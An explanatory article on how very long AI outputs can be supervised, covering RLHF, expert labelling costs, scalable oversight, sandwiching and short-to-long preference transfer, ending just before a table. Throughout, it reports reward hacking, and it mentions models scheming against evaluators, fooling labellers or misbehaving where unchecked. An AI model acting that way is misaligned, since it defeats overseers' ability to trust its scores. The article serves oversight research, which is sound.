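# Expert labelling and scalable oversight for very long AI outputs

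## What does it mean to supervise a very long output?

In machine learning, supervision means providing judgements from which a model learns what counts as good work. For large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, many of these judgements have come from people who read the models' answers and marked the better ones. This practice developed for answers that a person could read in a minute or two. Models now also answer questions about whole books, write research reports and carry out long tasks on a computer, which can involve hundreds of thousands of tokens of text (a token, the unit of text a model processes, is about three quarters of an English word).

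Few people have time to check such long outputs. A developer might pay qualified people to judge a small number of them carefully, and rely on the model to generalize from those judgments to the rest. Wei Dai and Ryan Greenblatt, who both write on AI safety, have discussed whether that would be enough. Alternatively, the developer can use other AI systems to help people judge the outputs, which researchers call scalable oversight.

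### How a judgement changes a model

The best-known training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it as a pipeline that starts with a model already trained to follow instructions using answers that people wrote. The model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the best one. Comparing two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one.

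Annotators cannot compare every output that training will generate, so developers fit a reward model: a second model that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y), as a prediction of how people would rate the response. The usual assumption ties these numbers to the annotators' choices as follows, with y₁ and y₂ standing for the two responses:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

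If two outputs have equal scores, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is one half, and if the first leads by two points, it is about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Formally, the algorithm maximises

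E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and answers, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and τ sets the price of drifting. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is only an approximation. A model under strong pressure to raise its score may find answers that exploit the errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

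In the standard version of this procedure, the reward applies to the whole response, however many tokens it contains, as Lambert (2025) explains in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A judge who spends a day evaluating a long document therefore gives a single number or preference.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces the human annotator who scores outputs. The attraction is largely price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label costs under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but a consistent bias remains, and a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit it. Kenton, Janzer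 and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model it scores. We should expect that gap when an older model supervises the training of its successor.

A third source of scores, verifiable rewards, replaces the judge with a program that checks the output. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the program extracts the final answer and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the prompt asks for code, the program runs tests on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents. It handles length unusually well, because comparing a final answer with a key takes no longer after ten thousand lines of working than after ten. But the score covers only what the program checks. For qualities that no program can settle,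 such as explanation or safety, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues for rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge, usually an AI model, uses to mark each response.

Many long tasks cannot be checked mechanically. Kenton and colleagues list several kinds of work that lack ground truth (a known correct answer to compare against): summaries of long documents and of coding agents' activity, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values.

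### Three kinds of length

A task can be long because the model reads a lot, writes a lot or takes many steps, and a judge has to do different work in each case.

Questions about novels pair a long input with a short answer. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), annotators wrote pairs of statements about recently published novels, one true and one false, and models had to say which was which. The output is a single word. A judge without the answer key has to find the evidence in the book. A sentence or two settles some claims, but others require reasoning over the entire plot. *DetectiveQA* (2024) puts the average time to read a 100,000-word novel at 3.5 hours. The English novels in *SagaScale* (2026), a test of the same type, average over 250,000 tokens, or nearly 190,000 words, which would take between six and seven hours to read at that pace.

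*CLIPPER* (2025) nonetheless reports an annotation bill of only $3,327 for 1,001 pairs of true and false statements, about $1.70 per statement. The price was low because the annotators had already read the books for their own reasons. A developer who wanted labels on documents that nobody reads for pleasure would also have to pay for the reading.

Deep-research reports, in which an AI agent searches for material on a question and writes up what it finds, are an example of a long written output. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), six agents each answered 12 research questions, producing 72 reports. Ten annotators with PhD-level training shared the work. For each question, three of them read all six reports and scored breadth, depth and overall quality from 1 to 10. Even this fairly small evaluation took 216 readings. None of the three scores specifically measures factual accuracy, which often takes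 the most work to assess. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) divides the assessment of such a report into quality, redundancy and factuality. A judge can assess the writing and spot repetition from the report alone, but checking the facts means opening its sources, which may be many times longer than the report.

An agent's trajectory is the record of every step it took, every tool it called and every result that came back. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined failed runs by agents that search for answers to questions. The average run contained 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, close to 49,000 words, even though the final answer might be a short phrase. How much a judge must read depends on what the judge wants to know. To find out whether the final answer is right, the judge can compare it with a known answer. To find out where the search went wrong, or whether the agent did something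 harmful on the way, the judge may have to read the whole record, because the evidence could be in any message. *SearchAuditor* considered unguided reading prohibitively slow and used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to propose suspicious passages, which human annotators then checked against the record.

### Three routes to a judgement

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave an influential statement of the problem in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He reduced supervision to a yes-or-no question whose correct answer exists but is not available to the supervisor, such as whether an agent harmed a human during a long trajectory. He said that such questions were then mostly easy enough that developers could pay people to answer them. He expected this to stop working, and saw generalisation and scalable oversight as two broad directions for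 what might follow.

In direct expert labelling, a paid, qualified person judges the output itself, without AI help. The method needs no new technique, and its labels are as good as the expert's judgement. Its weakness for long outputs is the number of labels it can produce.

Generalisation means supervising the cases that people can judge well and relying on the model to behave similarly in the others. The extreme version, which Leike called the "RLHF YOLO story", is to collect some human feedback and hope for the best. He had been sceptical of it but thought that researchers should run the experiment. Researchers usually study generalisation through weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model takes the human's place and labels data for a larger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak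 teacher and 1 if it does as well as it possibly could. In the OpenAI experiments that Leike described, strong models clearly outperformed their teachers on a range of language tasks but gained little at predicting human preferences, the task closest to RLHF. He cautioned that the comparison is only an analogy, because people are not small models.

The analogy fits long outputs imperfectly. The small model supplies many poor labels, whereas an expert who spends a day on one trajectory supplies very few labels, but very good ones. The lesson from the expert's handful of labelled outputs, perhaps shorter ones, has to generalise to thousands that nobody has read.

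*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably and effectively even after they reach and then pass broadly human-level performance. Its proponents rely on the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that AI help can make evaluation easier still. One form of help is a critique, in which a model describes an output's flaws in writing so that a person can confirm them instead of searching for them. Decomposition splits a judgement about a long output into smaller ones, so that no judge has to review the whole output. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

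The routes can be combined. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023), Leike suggested collecting preferences from people who had AI assistance, then training the strongest available model to generalise from them. He was reluctant to rely entirely on generalisation, calling it a "leap of faith", because a very capable model might work out which cases nobody could check and misbehave in those. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he was more optimistic about alignment as a whole, but acknowledged that there had been little progress on hard tasks without crisp answers, even though his colleagues at Anthropic had concentrated their scalable oversight research on such tasks for much of 2025.

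### Testing a method while experts still know the answer

If nobody knows the right answer, nobody can tell whether a method of supervision has found it. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues developed into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts use the oversight method, with the model's help, to do the task reliably. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they mark the result.

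Cotra used medical advice as an example. People without clinical training try to make a language model give only sound advice, with no access to doctors or the medical literature, and doctors then assess how well they did. The non-experts are in the same position as anyone supervising a model more capable than every expert, except that here doctors can catch the mistakes. If a method repeatedly succeeds on the first attempt, before doctors have assessed any of the results, there is some reason to trust it where no expert can check the output.

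Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, in which participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One task used specialised exam questions. The other used questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and limited participants to five minutes. The design requires participants who are weaker than the model, but one person in each group of five did too well without help, scoring 84% on the exam questions against 57% for the other four, and 89% on the stories against 49%. The researchers left both people out of the results.

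Leike, who supports sandwiching, pointed out in his talk that it stops working once there is no better-qualified human left to hire. One substitute he favoured is tampering, in which researchers insert a flaw into an output and test whether a judge notices. They may not know how good the original was, but the altered version is very probably worse. Making such flaws resemble natural ones is difficult.

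A reader's comment on Cotra's post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* raises a different worry, that the most likely failure is a system that looks good to human supervisors without being good. Experts are human supervisors too, and a sandwiching experiment cannot reveal errors they share with non-experts. A contributor to the online discussion *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization* recommends sandwiching-style tests for comparing the two approaches, but only on the assumption that the model is not scheming against its evaluators.

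### Too long to read, or too hard to judge

The two tasks that Bowman and colleagues chose are hard for different reasons. Participants could have read the story and answered the questions if they had been given half an hour. More time would have helped much less with the exam questions, because participants lacked the knowledge. Likewise, an output can be too long to read in the time available, or too hard to judge even after someone has read it.

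Whether labelling is affordable depends on who is paying and how many labels they need. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human verdicts on AI judges, took about 20 minutes per trajectory on customer-service tasks and 30 on data-analysis code, with the errors flagged by an AI judge shown beside the record. InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. Reading two trajectories per prompt, at 20 minutes each, would take 22,000 hours, or about eleven years of full-time work for one person. That would be affordable for a large AI company but not for most university groups. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers only 1,794 coding-agent trajectories, with more than 63,000 steps in total, but still describes purely manual annotation as prohibitively expensive.

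Money helps less with the other difficulty. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), master's and doctoral students in computer science reviewed the complete histories of failed agent runs, knowing the task and the outcome, and identified the step where each failure originated. When two students reviewed the same run, they named the same step in 40.3% of comparisons and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. The disagreement did not come from skipped reading, though part of it may come from the question, since a failure can have several plausible beginnings.

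Annotators for *Failure as a Process* also reviewed complete trajectories, but they agreed much more closely. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.78 and 0.94. However, they started from a draft annotation by Claude Opus 4.6, so the draft may account for some of their agreement.

In January 2026 Leike wrote that people could still read and understand what models produced, although by then Claude was doing most of the transcript reading at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a possible future with millions of lines of code that are too complicated for people to parse. Hiring more readers would deal with the length, but each reader would still have code they could not follow.

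## Could a thousand expensive expert labels be enough?

In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in up to a million tokens. Wei Dai pointed out soon afterwards that Google had reported training it with RLHF. AI companies were building systems whose work people would struggle to check, and they were not yet deploying scalable oversight methods such as debate. He asked whether this was good or bad news.

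Dai guessed that Google had collected feedback on a narrow range of long contexts from raters who already knew them, because paying people to read varied million-token contexts from scratch would cost too much. If he was right, the good news would be that RLHF was still working, and that models followed human preferences even on material unlike their training examples. The bad news would be that developers had not invested enough in scalable oversight, or that its methods were too costly or did not work. Early user reports were inconclusive. In one, the model failed to notice the words "iPhone 15" inserted into a book, but it was unclear whether RLHF or something else caused this.

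Ryan Greenblatt replied that developers probably were relying on generalisation, but he questioned the assumption about cost. He found it plausible that after a lot of RLHF on short contexts, a model would need only thousands of long-context samples. A budget of $2,000,000 for 1,000 samples would allow $2,000 each, which buys perhaps ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. In a more generous version, 100 skilled employees would each spend five days per label and finish all 1,000 in 50 days. He doubted that anyone had started labelling with this much effort, but thought they probably should.

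He cautioned that people who spent that long on one label would almost certainly ask another language model for help, which would already make the plan a simple form of scalable oversight. Like Leike, he also preferred not to depend on generalisation if the model might be scheming, that is, behaving well under supervision to pursue other aims later.

### What the money buys

Greenblatt's divisions are correct, but they don't show how much an expert can read in the time. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An expert would cover a fifth of it in ten hours and four fifths in five eight-hour days. At the faster pace that *DetectiveQA* gives for novels, a full reading takes about 26 hours, so five days would be enough but ten hours would not. An engineer looking for mistakes in code would presumably read more slowly than someone reading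 a detective novel.

The table uses the slower pace and Greenblatt's implied rate of $200 an hour.

| What the expert does for each label | Hours | Cost per label | Cost of 1,000 labels | Working days for 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for ten hours | 10 | $2,000 | $2 million | 12.5 |
| Works for five days | 40 | $8,000 | $8 million | 50 |
| Reads one million-token text | 50 | $10,000 | $10 million | 62.5 |
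| Reads and compares two such texts | 100 | $20,000 | $20 million | 125 |

The last row matters because RLHF usually relies on comparisons. If the task is to answer a question about a long document, the expert can read the document once and then compare two short answers. The expert can also compare answers to other questions about the same document without rereading it. With 20 questions per document, the reading costs $500 per label, although 1,000 labels would then cover only 50 documents. This approach doesn't save money on agent trajectories, because each attempt at a task produces a new record to read.

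A leading AI company could afford any of these sums. But InstructGPT used about 33,000 comparisons, which would cost $660 million at $20,000 each, and that would be harder to justify. Whether expert labelling is affordable therefore depends mostly on whether 1,000 labels can be as useful as tens of thousands.

### Adding cheap labels to expensive ones

Greenblatt suggested one way to stretch the expensive labels: train the reward model on hundreds of thousands of weak labels and just 1,000 very good ones. The reward model would have two heads, which are small output layers on top of a shared network. One head learns to predict the weak label. The other learns to predict the difference between the weak label and the strong one, and the final score is the sum:

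r(x, y) = w(x, y) + d(x, y)

Here w is the predicted weak score for response y to prompt x, and d is the predicted correction. If the experts give preferences instead of scores, the developer can't directly compute the difference between expert and weak scores. The developer could instead hold w fixed and adjust d until the sums w + d make the experts' choices as probable as possible under the preference formula used to fit ordinary reward models.

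This should save labels if the correction is simpler than the whole judgement. Suppose hurried raters judge research reports sensibly but overrate those with long lists of references. A thousand expert labels might well be enough to teach the second head to lower the scores of padded reports, though they would be too few to teach a model from scratch what a good report is. Errors without an obvious pattern are harder to correct. If the rater missed a false figure on page 300, the expert's lower score shows that something was wrong with that report, but it will help the network score other reports only if the network can recognise false figures itself.

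Some months after the exchange, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested a related mixture in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained Llama-3 8B, an open model of moderate size, on yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, including science questions and commonsense reasoning. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a much smaller model that had first learned each task from 8,000 correctly labelled examples. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. These dollars were fictitious, because the tasks they had in mind would need far more expensive labels. They trained the larger model first on the weak labels, then on a separate set of correct ones.

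The best way to spend the money changed with the budget:

- **Quantity-dominant, up to $64.** All the money should go on weak labels, because even these are too few to finish the training.
- **Mixed, from $256 to $512.** Weak labels have taught the model most of what they can, so some of the money should go on correct ones.
- **Quality-dominant, from $1,024.** The developer can afford enough correct labels to train the model almost as far as it will go, and should buy nothing else.

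These thresholds come from an average over five tasks. In a comparison on three tasks, this two-stage training reached at most 70% accuracy at $65, 77% at $257 and 87% at $4,097. Its best mixture at $257 contained about nine weak labels for every correct one, or roughly 1,200 weak and 135 correct labels, with about half the money spent on each kind.

At these prices, Greenblatt's 1,000 strong labels would cost $1,000, which is close to the point where weak labels stop being worth buying. Adding 100,000 weak labels would cost another $10,000, which would be better spent on strong ones. His mixture makes more sense at real prices, because the gap between strong and weak label prices is much wider. At Lambert's estimate of under a cent per AI label, 100,000 weak labels would cost less than $1,000, which is less than half the price of one ten-hour expert label. An AI judge that had to process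 a million tokens per label would cost more, but still much less than 50 hours of an engineer's time.

Larger models also needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, training on 256 or 1,024 correct labels drew out most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but was less reliable for the 8B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten examples, although Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's earlier training may have made this test unusually easy for it.

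The results are encouraging for Greenblatt's proposal, provided the model already has the relevant knowledge. Mallen and Belrose call their procedure elicitation, meaning that the labels train the model to report what it knows and teach it little that is new. A few hundred examples can make the task clear to a model, but they may not help it find a serious mistake in a 500,000-token trajectory if it could not already do so. The experiments also used short questions with two possible answers, and no other model was being trained to get high scores from the resulting model. Their tests were not reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%, which a developer might need when looking for rare but harmful actions. Nobody trained a second head to predict a correction, so these experiments did not test the two-head design.

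### Getting more from each label

A reward model that starts with no training on preferences can learn very little from 1,000 comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters and trained smaller ones on its choices. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Greenblatt's plan avoids this problem by doing the short-context training first, so its success depends on how much of that training carries over to long material.

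He thought experiments on how many labels RLHF needs in a new domain were "surprisingly underdone". Research in 2026 has reduced the number of labels needed, but mainly for short responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared the usual procedure, which collects all the labels before training the model, with an online one that updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. Their best version also selects which responses the rater compares. The language model writes 16 responses to a prompt, 100 slightly different reward predictors score them, and the rater chooses between the pair over which the predictors disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched the usual procedure trained on 200,000.

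The rater was a simulation built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the model being trained was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Asghari and colleagues project that the tenfold saving would grow to a thousandfold at a million labels, and the same trend implies a smaller saving for a project with only 1,000 labels. They also expect people to need AI assistance once responses become too complex to compare unaided.

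Slow labels are awkward to use in online training. At 64 choices per batch, 20,000 choices require more than 300 batches, and collecting them would take about six years if each batch took five working days. The schedule is much easier with 1,000 labels. If a hundred experts together returned 100 labels every five days, the model could be updated ten times within Greenblatt's 50 days, and he mentioned that labels could arrive gradually during training.

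Disagreement between models can also help decide how to use limited expert time. *AERO* (2026) uses it to choose which comparisons to send to a costly oracle, the source of the best available labels. Mallen and Belrose tried a similar idea, buying correct labels for the examples on which the model was least certain, but it made little difference. At a budget of $257, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, a gain no larger than the variation between runs. At $1,025, it did not rise at all.

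*MemReward* (2026) uses a graph that links related examples to predict rewards for the unlabelled ones. With true labels for 20% of the examples, it came within 2.10 points of training with true labels for all of them. The predictions may have contributed only a little to this result. Flipping each one with a probability of one half, which turns it into noise, lowered a small model's average score by only 1.01 points.

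These savings depend on the labels covering the cases the developer cares about. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) warns that reward models trained on a weaker model's labels can improve on familiar data without improving as much when preferences shift. A reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of weak labels for short answers could have this problem when the developer applies it to long ones.

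### Why labels age

Labels also become less useful as training goes on, because of reward hacking. The model being trained (the policy) learns to exploit the reward model's errors, and its outputs drift away from those the experts labelled. The experts' labels can't correct one of these errors if the original policy never produced anything similar for them to read.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to this process. If d is the square root of the KL distance between the trained policy and the original, then the score from their stand-in for human raters followed

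R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α sets how fast the score improves at first and β sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the improvement. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond it the true score falls while the reward model's own score continues to rise. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so a later peak, and more labels also reduced the damage.

The usual remedy is to label the new outputs and retrain. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this four times, each time collecting new preferences on 1,000 instructions, again from a larger reward model instead of people. After one round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive. The best results came from restarting the policy from its original state each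 round and keeping all the old labels, which were therefore still useful. A policy that had already exploited the reward model was hard to repair by further training.

Most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues used short instructions and very small models (the policy had 410 million parameters), so we can't infer from their results how many rounds a large agent would need. Four rounds of 1,000 comparisons between million-token outputs would cost $80 million at $20,000 per comparison and occupy 100 experts for 500 working days. Dividing the original 1,000 labels into four batches of 250 would keep the cost down, but the first reward model would have very little to learn from.

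A developer may not notice when the labels are out of date, because the reward model can still do well on a fixed test. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories using the preferences of AI judges. Their reference for quality was a larger model trained to predict readers' votes on Reddit stories. One version of a judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of test pairs and a later version on 82.3%, yet training with the earlier version produced a better writing model. The test pairs were stories by people, but during training the judges had to score stories from a model that was changing in response to their scores.

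### Does scale make it worse?

Dai quoted a commenter who had done early RLHF work for Gemini. The commenter reported that larger models exploit the reward model more, and that developers have to keep collecting preferences and retraining or the model produces nonsense. Dai took this as some evidence that RLHF generalises poorly beyond its training distribution.

Greenblatt thought these were largely separate matters. Training selects for outputs that exploit the reward model, whereas nothing similar selects for bad behaviour on a new kind of document. He was also sceptical that scale makes exploitation worse. The reward model is normally the same size as the policy, so both grow together, and he expected larger models to learn more from each label. He considered the work by Gao and colleagues more reliable than the comment. He accepted, though, that larger models would probably get better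 at fooling human labellers.

Gao and colleagues' results support him, though they tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The larger policy gained less from training, but both policies' true scores peaked after almost the same amount of drift, and the gap between predicted and true scores was nearly identical for the two.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for more recent policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to answer medical questions. A weak AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked each answer against a list of criteria, and three stronger models checked the marks. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The rise was about the same for all three policy sizes. With a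 better judge the share stayed between 15% and 21%, so in this setting the judge's quality mattered far more than the policy's size.

Some evidence also supports the commenter's experience. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of several sizes against a judge of fixed size that reasoned before giving its verdict. The largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest peak, but it peaked at around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, however, larger policies did better. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and the measured rate rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion.

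Other studies found less hacking in stronger models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hacking declined with model size, though the rate at 32 billion parameters was still 11.9% with the best combination of reward and data. On the long coding tasks in *SpecBench* (2026), more capable agents had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, but none closed it. The *SpecBench* result is only indirect evidence in the dispute, because the agents were trying to pass visible tests, not to score well with a model of human preferences.

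The evidence only partly supports Greenblatt's point about the reward model growing alongside the policy. Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer. But *HARVE* (2026) compared eight public reward models on pairs of good and deliberately hacked answers. One with 20 billion parameters did worse on most kinds of hack than models with 3 and 8 billion parameters from another family. A developer who scales up both models together therefore can't count on the first thousand labels being enough for all of training, and would do well to save some of the experts' time for outputs from late in training.

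## Does training on short material carry over to long material?

Greenblatt assumes the model has already learned most of what people want from short-context labels, so his plan needs only about a thousand long-context ones. Dai could only guess whether Google had trained Gemini this way. Meta, however, published accounts of how it trained its Llama models for long contexts, and it used little or no human labelling of long material.

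### What Meta did with Llama

In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended Llama 2 to read up to 32,768 tokens. They considered human labels especially expensive for long contexts, because dense legal or scientific documents are hard to annotate even for skilled people. So they reused the short examples that Meta had collected for RLHF on Llama 2 Chat, and added long examples written by Llama 2 Chat. They gave it a random chunk of a long document, and it wrote a question and answer about the chunk, then checked the answer. The training example paired that question and answer with the original long document, so the new model had to find the relevant passage.

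On ZeroSCROLLS, a set of ten long-document tasks, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 37.7, slightly above the 36.7 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-16k. It did particularly well at answering questions, the skill the synthetic examples had taught. But the short examples don't account for all of this result, because the model had already trained on another 400 billion tokens of text in long sequences and could already process long documents.

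*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that long-context examples made up only 0.1% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later papers often cite this figure as the share of Llama 3.1's alignment data, but it applies only to that stage. When Meta first tried short examples alone, the model lost a significant part of the long-context ability it had gained in pretraining. Mixing in 0.1% of long examples gave the best balance between short and long tasks. The long examples were synthetic because Meta found it largely impractical to have people read such long texts. Earlier versions of Llama 3 wrote questions about chunks of 8,000 tokens, summarised the parts of documents and then summarised those summaries, and produced coding tasks from whole repositories.

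The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is closer to what Greenblatt had in mind. It trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Meta used only short pairs, and long-context performance did not suffer if the model was already good at long tasks. Meta suspected this was because DPO involved fewer training steps. The finding is reassuring, but it shows only that training on short pairs did no harm. For tasks with several tool calls, Meta collected human preferences, but its annotators compared one message at a time.

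Whether a model needs long examples in its fine-tuning data, even as 0.1% of the total, seems to depend on the rest of its training. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), fine-tuning on conversations that averaged 1,200 tokens gave strong long-context results, and adding as little as 1% of synthetic long data made them worse. The paper suggests that long examples may have helped other models because those models had too little long-context training beforehand, or because Meta's much larger set of short examples would have weakened long-context ability without them.

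The content of the short examples also matters. *Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025) found that general instructions were not enough, but a few examples about using a supplied text helped considerably. Even when those texts were short, the model retrieved facts hidden in up to 32,000 tokens with above 90% accuracy. Training on long texts was better, with almost perfect scores.

### Borrowing preferences from a shorter text

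Some methods deliberately transfer short-context preferences to long contexts. *LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model often answers a question better when it sees only the relevant passage. The method takes a chunk of up to 32,000 tokens from a long document and has the model write a question about it. The model then answers the question twice, once from the chunk alone and once from the whole document, and training treats the first answer as the better one. If the question is about one clause in a long contract, the model is trained to answer from the whole contract as it would if it had seen only the passage containing that clause.

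DPO normally measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour on the same input. This is a poor anchor here, because the original model handles the whole document badly. LongPO therefore compares the new model's behaviour on the long input with the original model's behaviour on the chunk. Leaving out a term that is the same for both answers, the implied reward is

r(x_long, y) = τ log [π(y | x_long) / π_ref(y | x_short)]

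where x_long is the question with the whole document, x_short is the question with the chunk, and the other symbols mean what they did for RLHF.

Mistral-7B, a small open model, improved from 13.8 to 39.3 on ∞Bench, which tests summarising and question answering on texts of over 100,000 tokens. GPT-4 scored 34.8, and Mistral-7B trained with ordinary DPO on the same pairs scored 25.6. On RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and reasoning tasks, Mistral-7B rose from 66.4 to 86.1. Some of this improvement came from further training on long text, which the method includes, rather than from the preferences.

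The gains were less consistent on LongBench-Chat, where models respond to realistic requests about long documents and GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. Mistral's score rose from 4.10 to 5.42, but that of a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 5.80 to 5.75, even though its ∞Bench score had risen by 13 points.

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SoLoPO*, pointed out that LongPO never checks whether the answer from the chunk is actually better. They used questions with known answers instead, so they could pair a correct response with an incorrect one. Their short input contained the relevant documents, about 1,100 tokens on average, and their long input added unrelated documents to bring it to about 7,500. In simplified form, training minimises

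L_pref(x_short) + α · |r(x_short, y_w) − r(x_long, y_w)|

The first term is the usual preference loss, which teaches the model to favour the correct response y_w over the incorrect one y_l given the short input. The second term penalises the model if its implied reward for the correct response changes when the input includes the unrelated documents, and α sets the size of the penalty.

To see why this should help, write the lead of the correct response on the long input as its lead on the short input plus two changes:

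r(x_long, y_w) − r(x_long, y_l) = [r(x_short, y_w) − r(x_short, y_l)] + [r(x_long, y_w) − r(x_short, y_w)] − [r(x_long, y_l) − r(x_short, y_l)]

If the unrelated documents change neither reward, the model prefers the correct response as strongly on the long input as on the short one. Sun and colleagues prove a related bound on the long-context loss, assuming that extra text never makes it easier to tell the better response from the worse one. In practice, they got better results by aligning only the correct response.

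SoLoPO's best version raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 34.4 to 49.5 on question answering from LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, level with a model ten times its size. On RULER questions, the score rose from 44.0 to 65.1. The public LongPO version of the same model scored 32.9 on the LongBench questions, slightly worse than the original, although a version retrained on SoLoPO's data reached 43.7. LongPO's large gains on ∞Bench therefore don't guarantee gains on other benchmarks.

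Both methods require the relevant part of the text to be known. LongPO meets this requirement by generating the question from the chunk, and SoLoPO by adding documents known to be irrelevant. If every part matters, as in translation, the short and long inputs are identical, so SoLoPO has nothing to transfer. Reviewing an agent's trajectory for harmful actions presents a similar problem, because nobody knows in advance which steps can safely be left out. Sun and colleagues leave generating long outputs to future work.

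### Training on long material itself

The alternative is to train on long examples. For *LongAlign* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2024), Claude 2.1 wrote tasks and answers for 10,000 documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 3.73 on LongBench-Chat when its fine-tuning included none of these examples, 5.97 with 5,000 and 6.21 with all 10,000. The first 5,000 examples provided 90% of the improvement. Variety also mattered. Using 12,000 examples from another dataset instead, whose long questions came only from academic papers and books, raised the score to only 4.46.

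LongAlign needs good answers for the model to imitate. *LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an AI judge to score a model's own answers from 0 to 10 on four qualities, then averages the scores. The judge assesses helpfulness and logic from the question and answer alone. For faithfulness, it splits the answer into factual statements and checks each against passages retrieved from the document. For completeness, it goes through the document in parts of 4,096 tokens, extracts anything relevant to the question, and checks whether the answer covers it. This takes tens of model calls per question.

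Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with human preferences on 464 pairs of answers. LongReward agreed with people on 66.2% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. A conventional reward model that could not see the document agreed on 58.3%, and LongReward's AI judge agreed on 57.1% when it read the whole document and just chose an answer. Without the faithfulness and completeness checks, LongReward's agreement fell to 57.8%, so its advantage depended on consulting the document. The test was fairly narrow, because all the answers came from one model and LongBench-Chat has only 50 questions.

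Two of these projects also trained models only on preferences about short material, which is the most direct test of whether preferences carry over to long material. The table shows the results with DPO. Scores are comparable only within a row.

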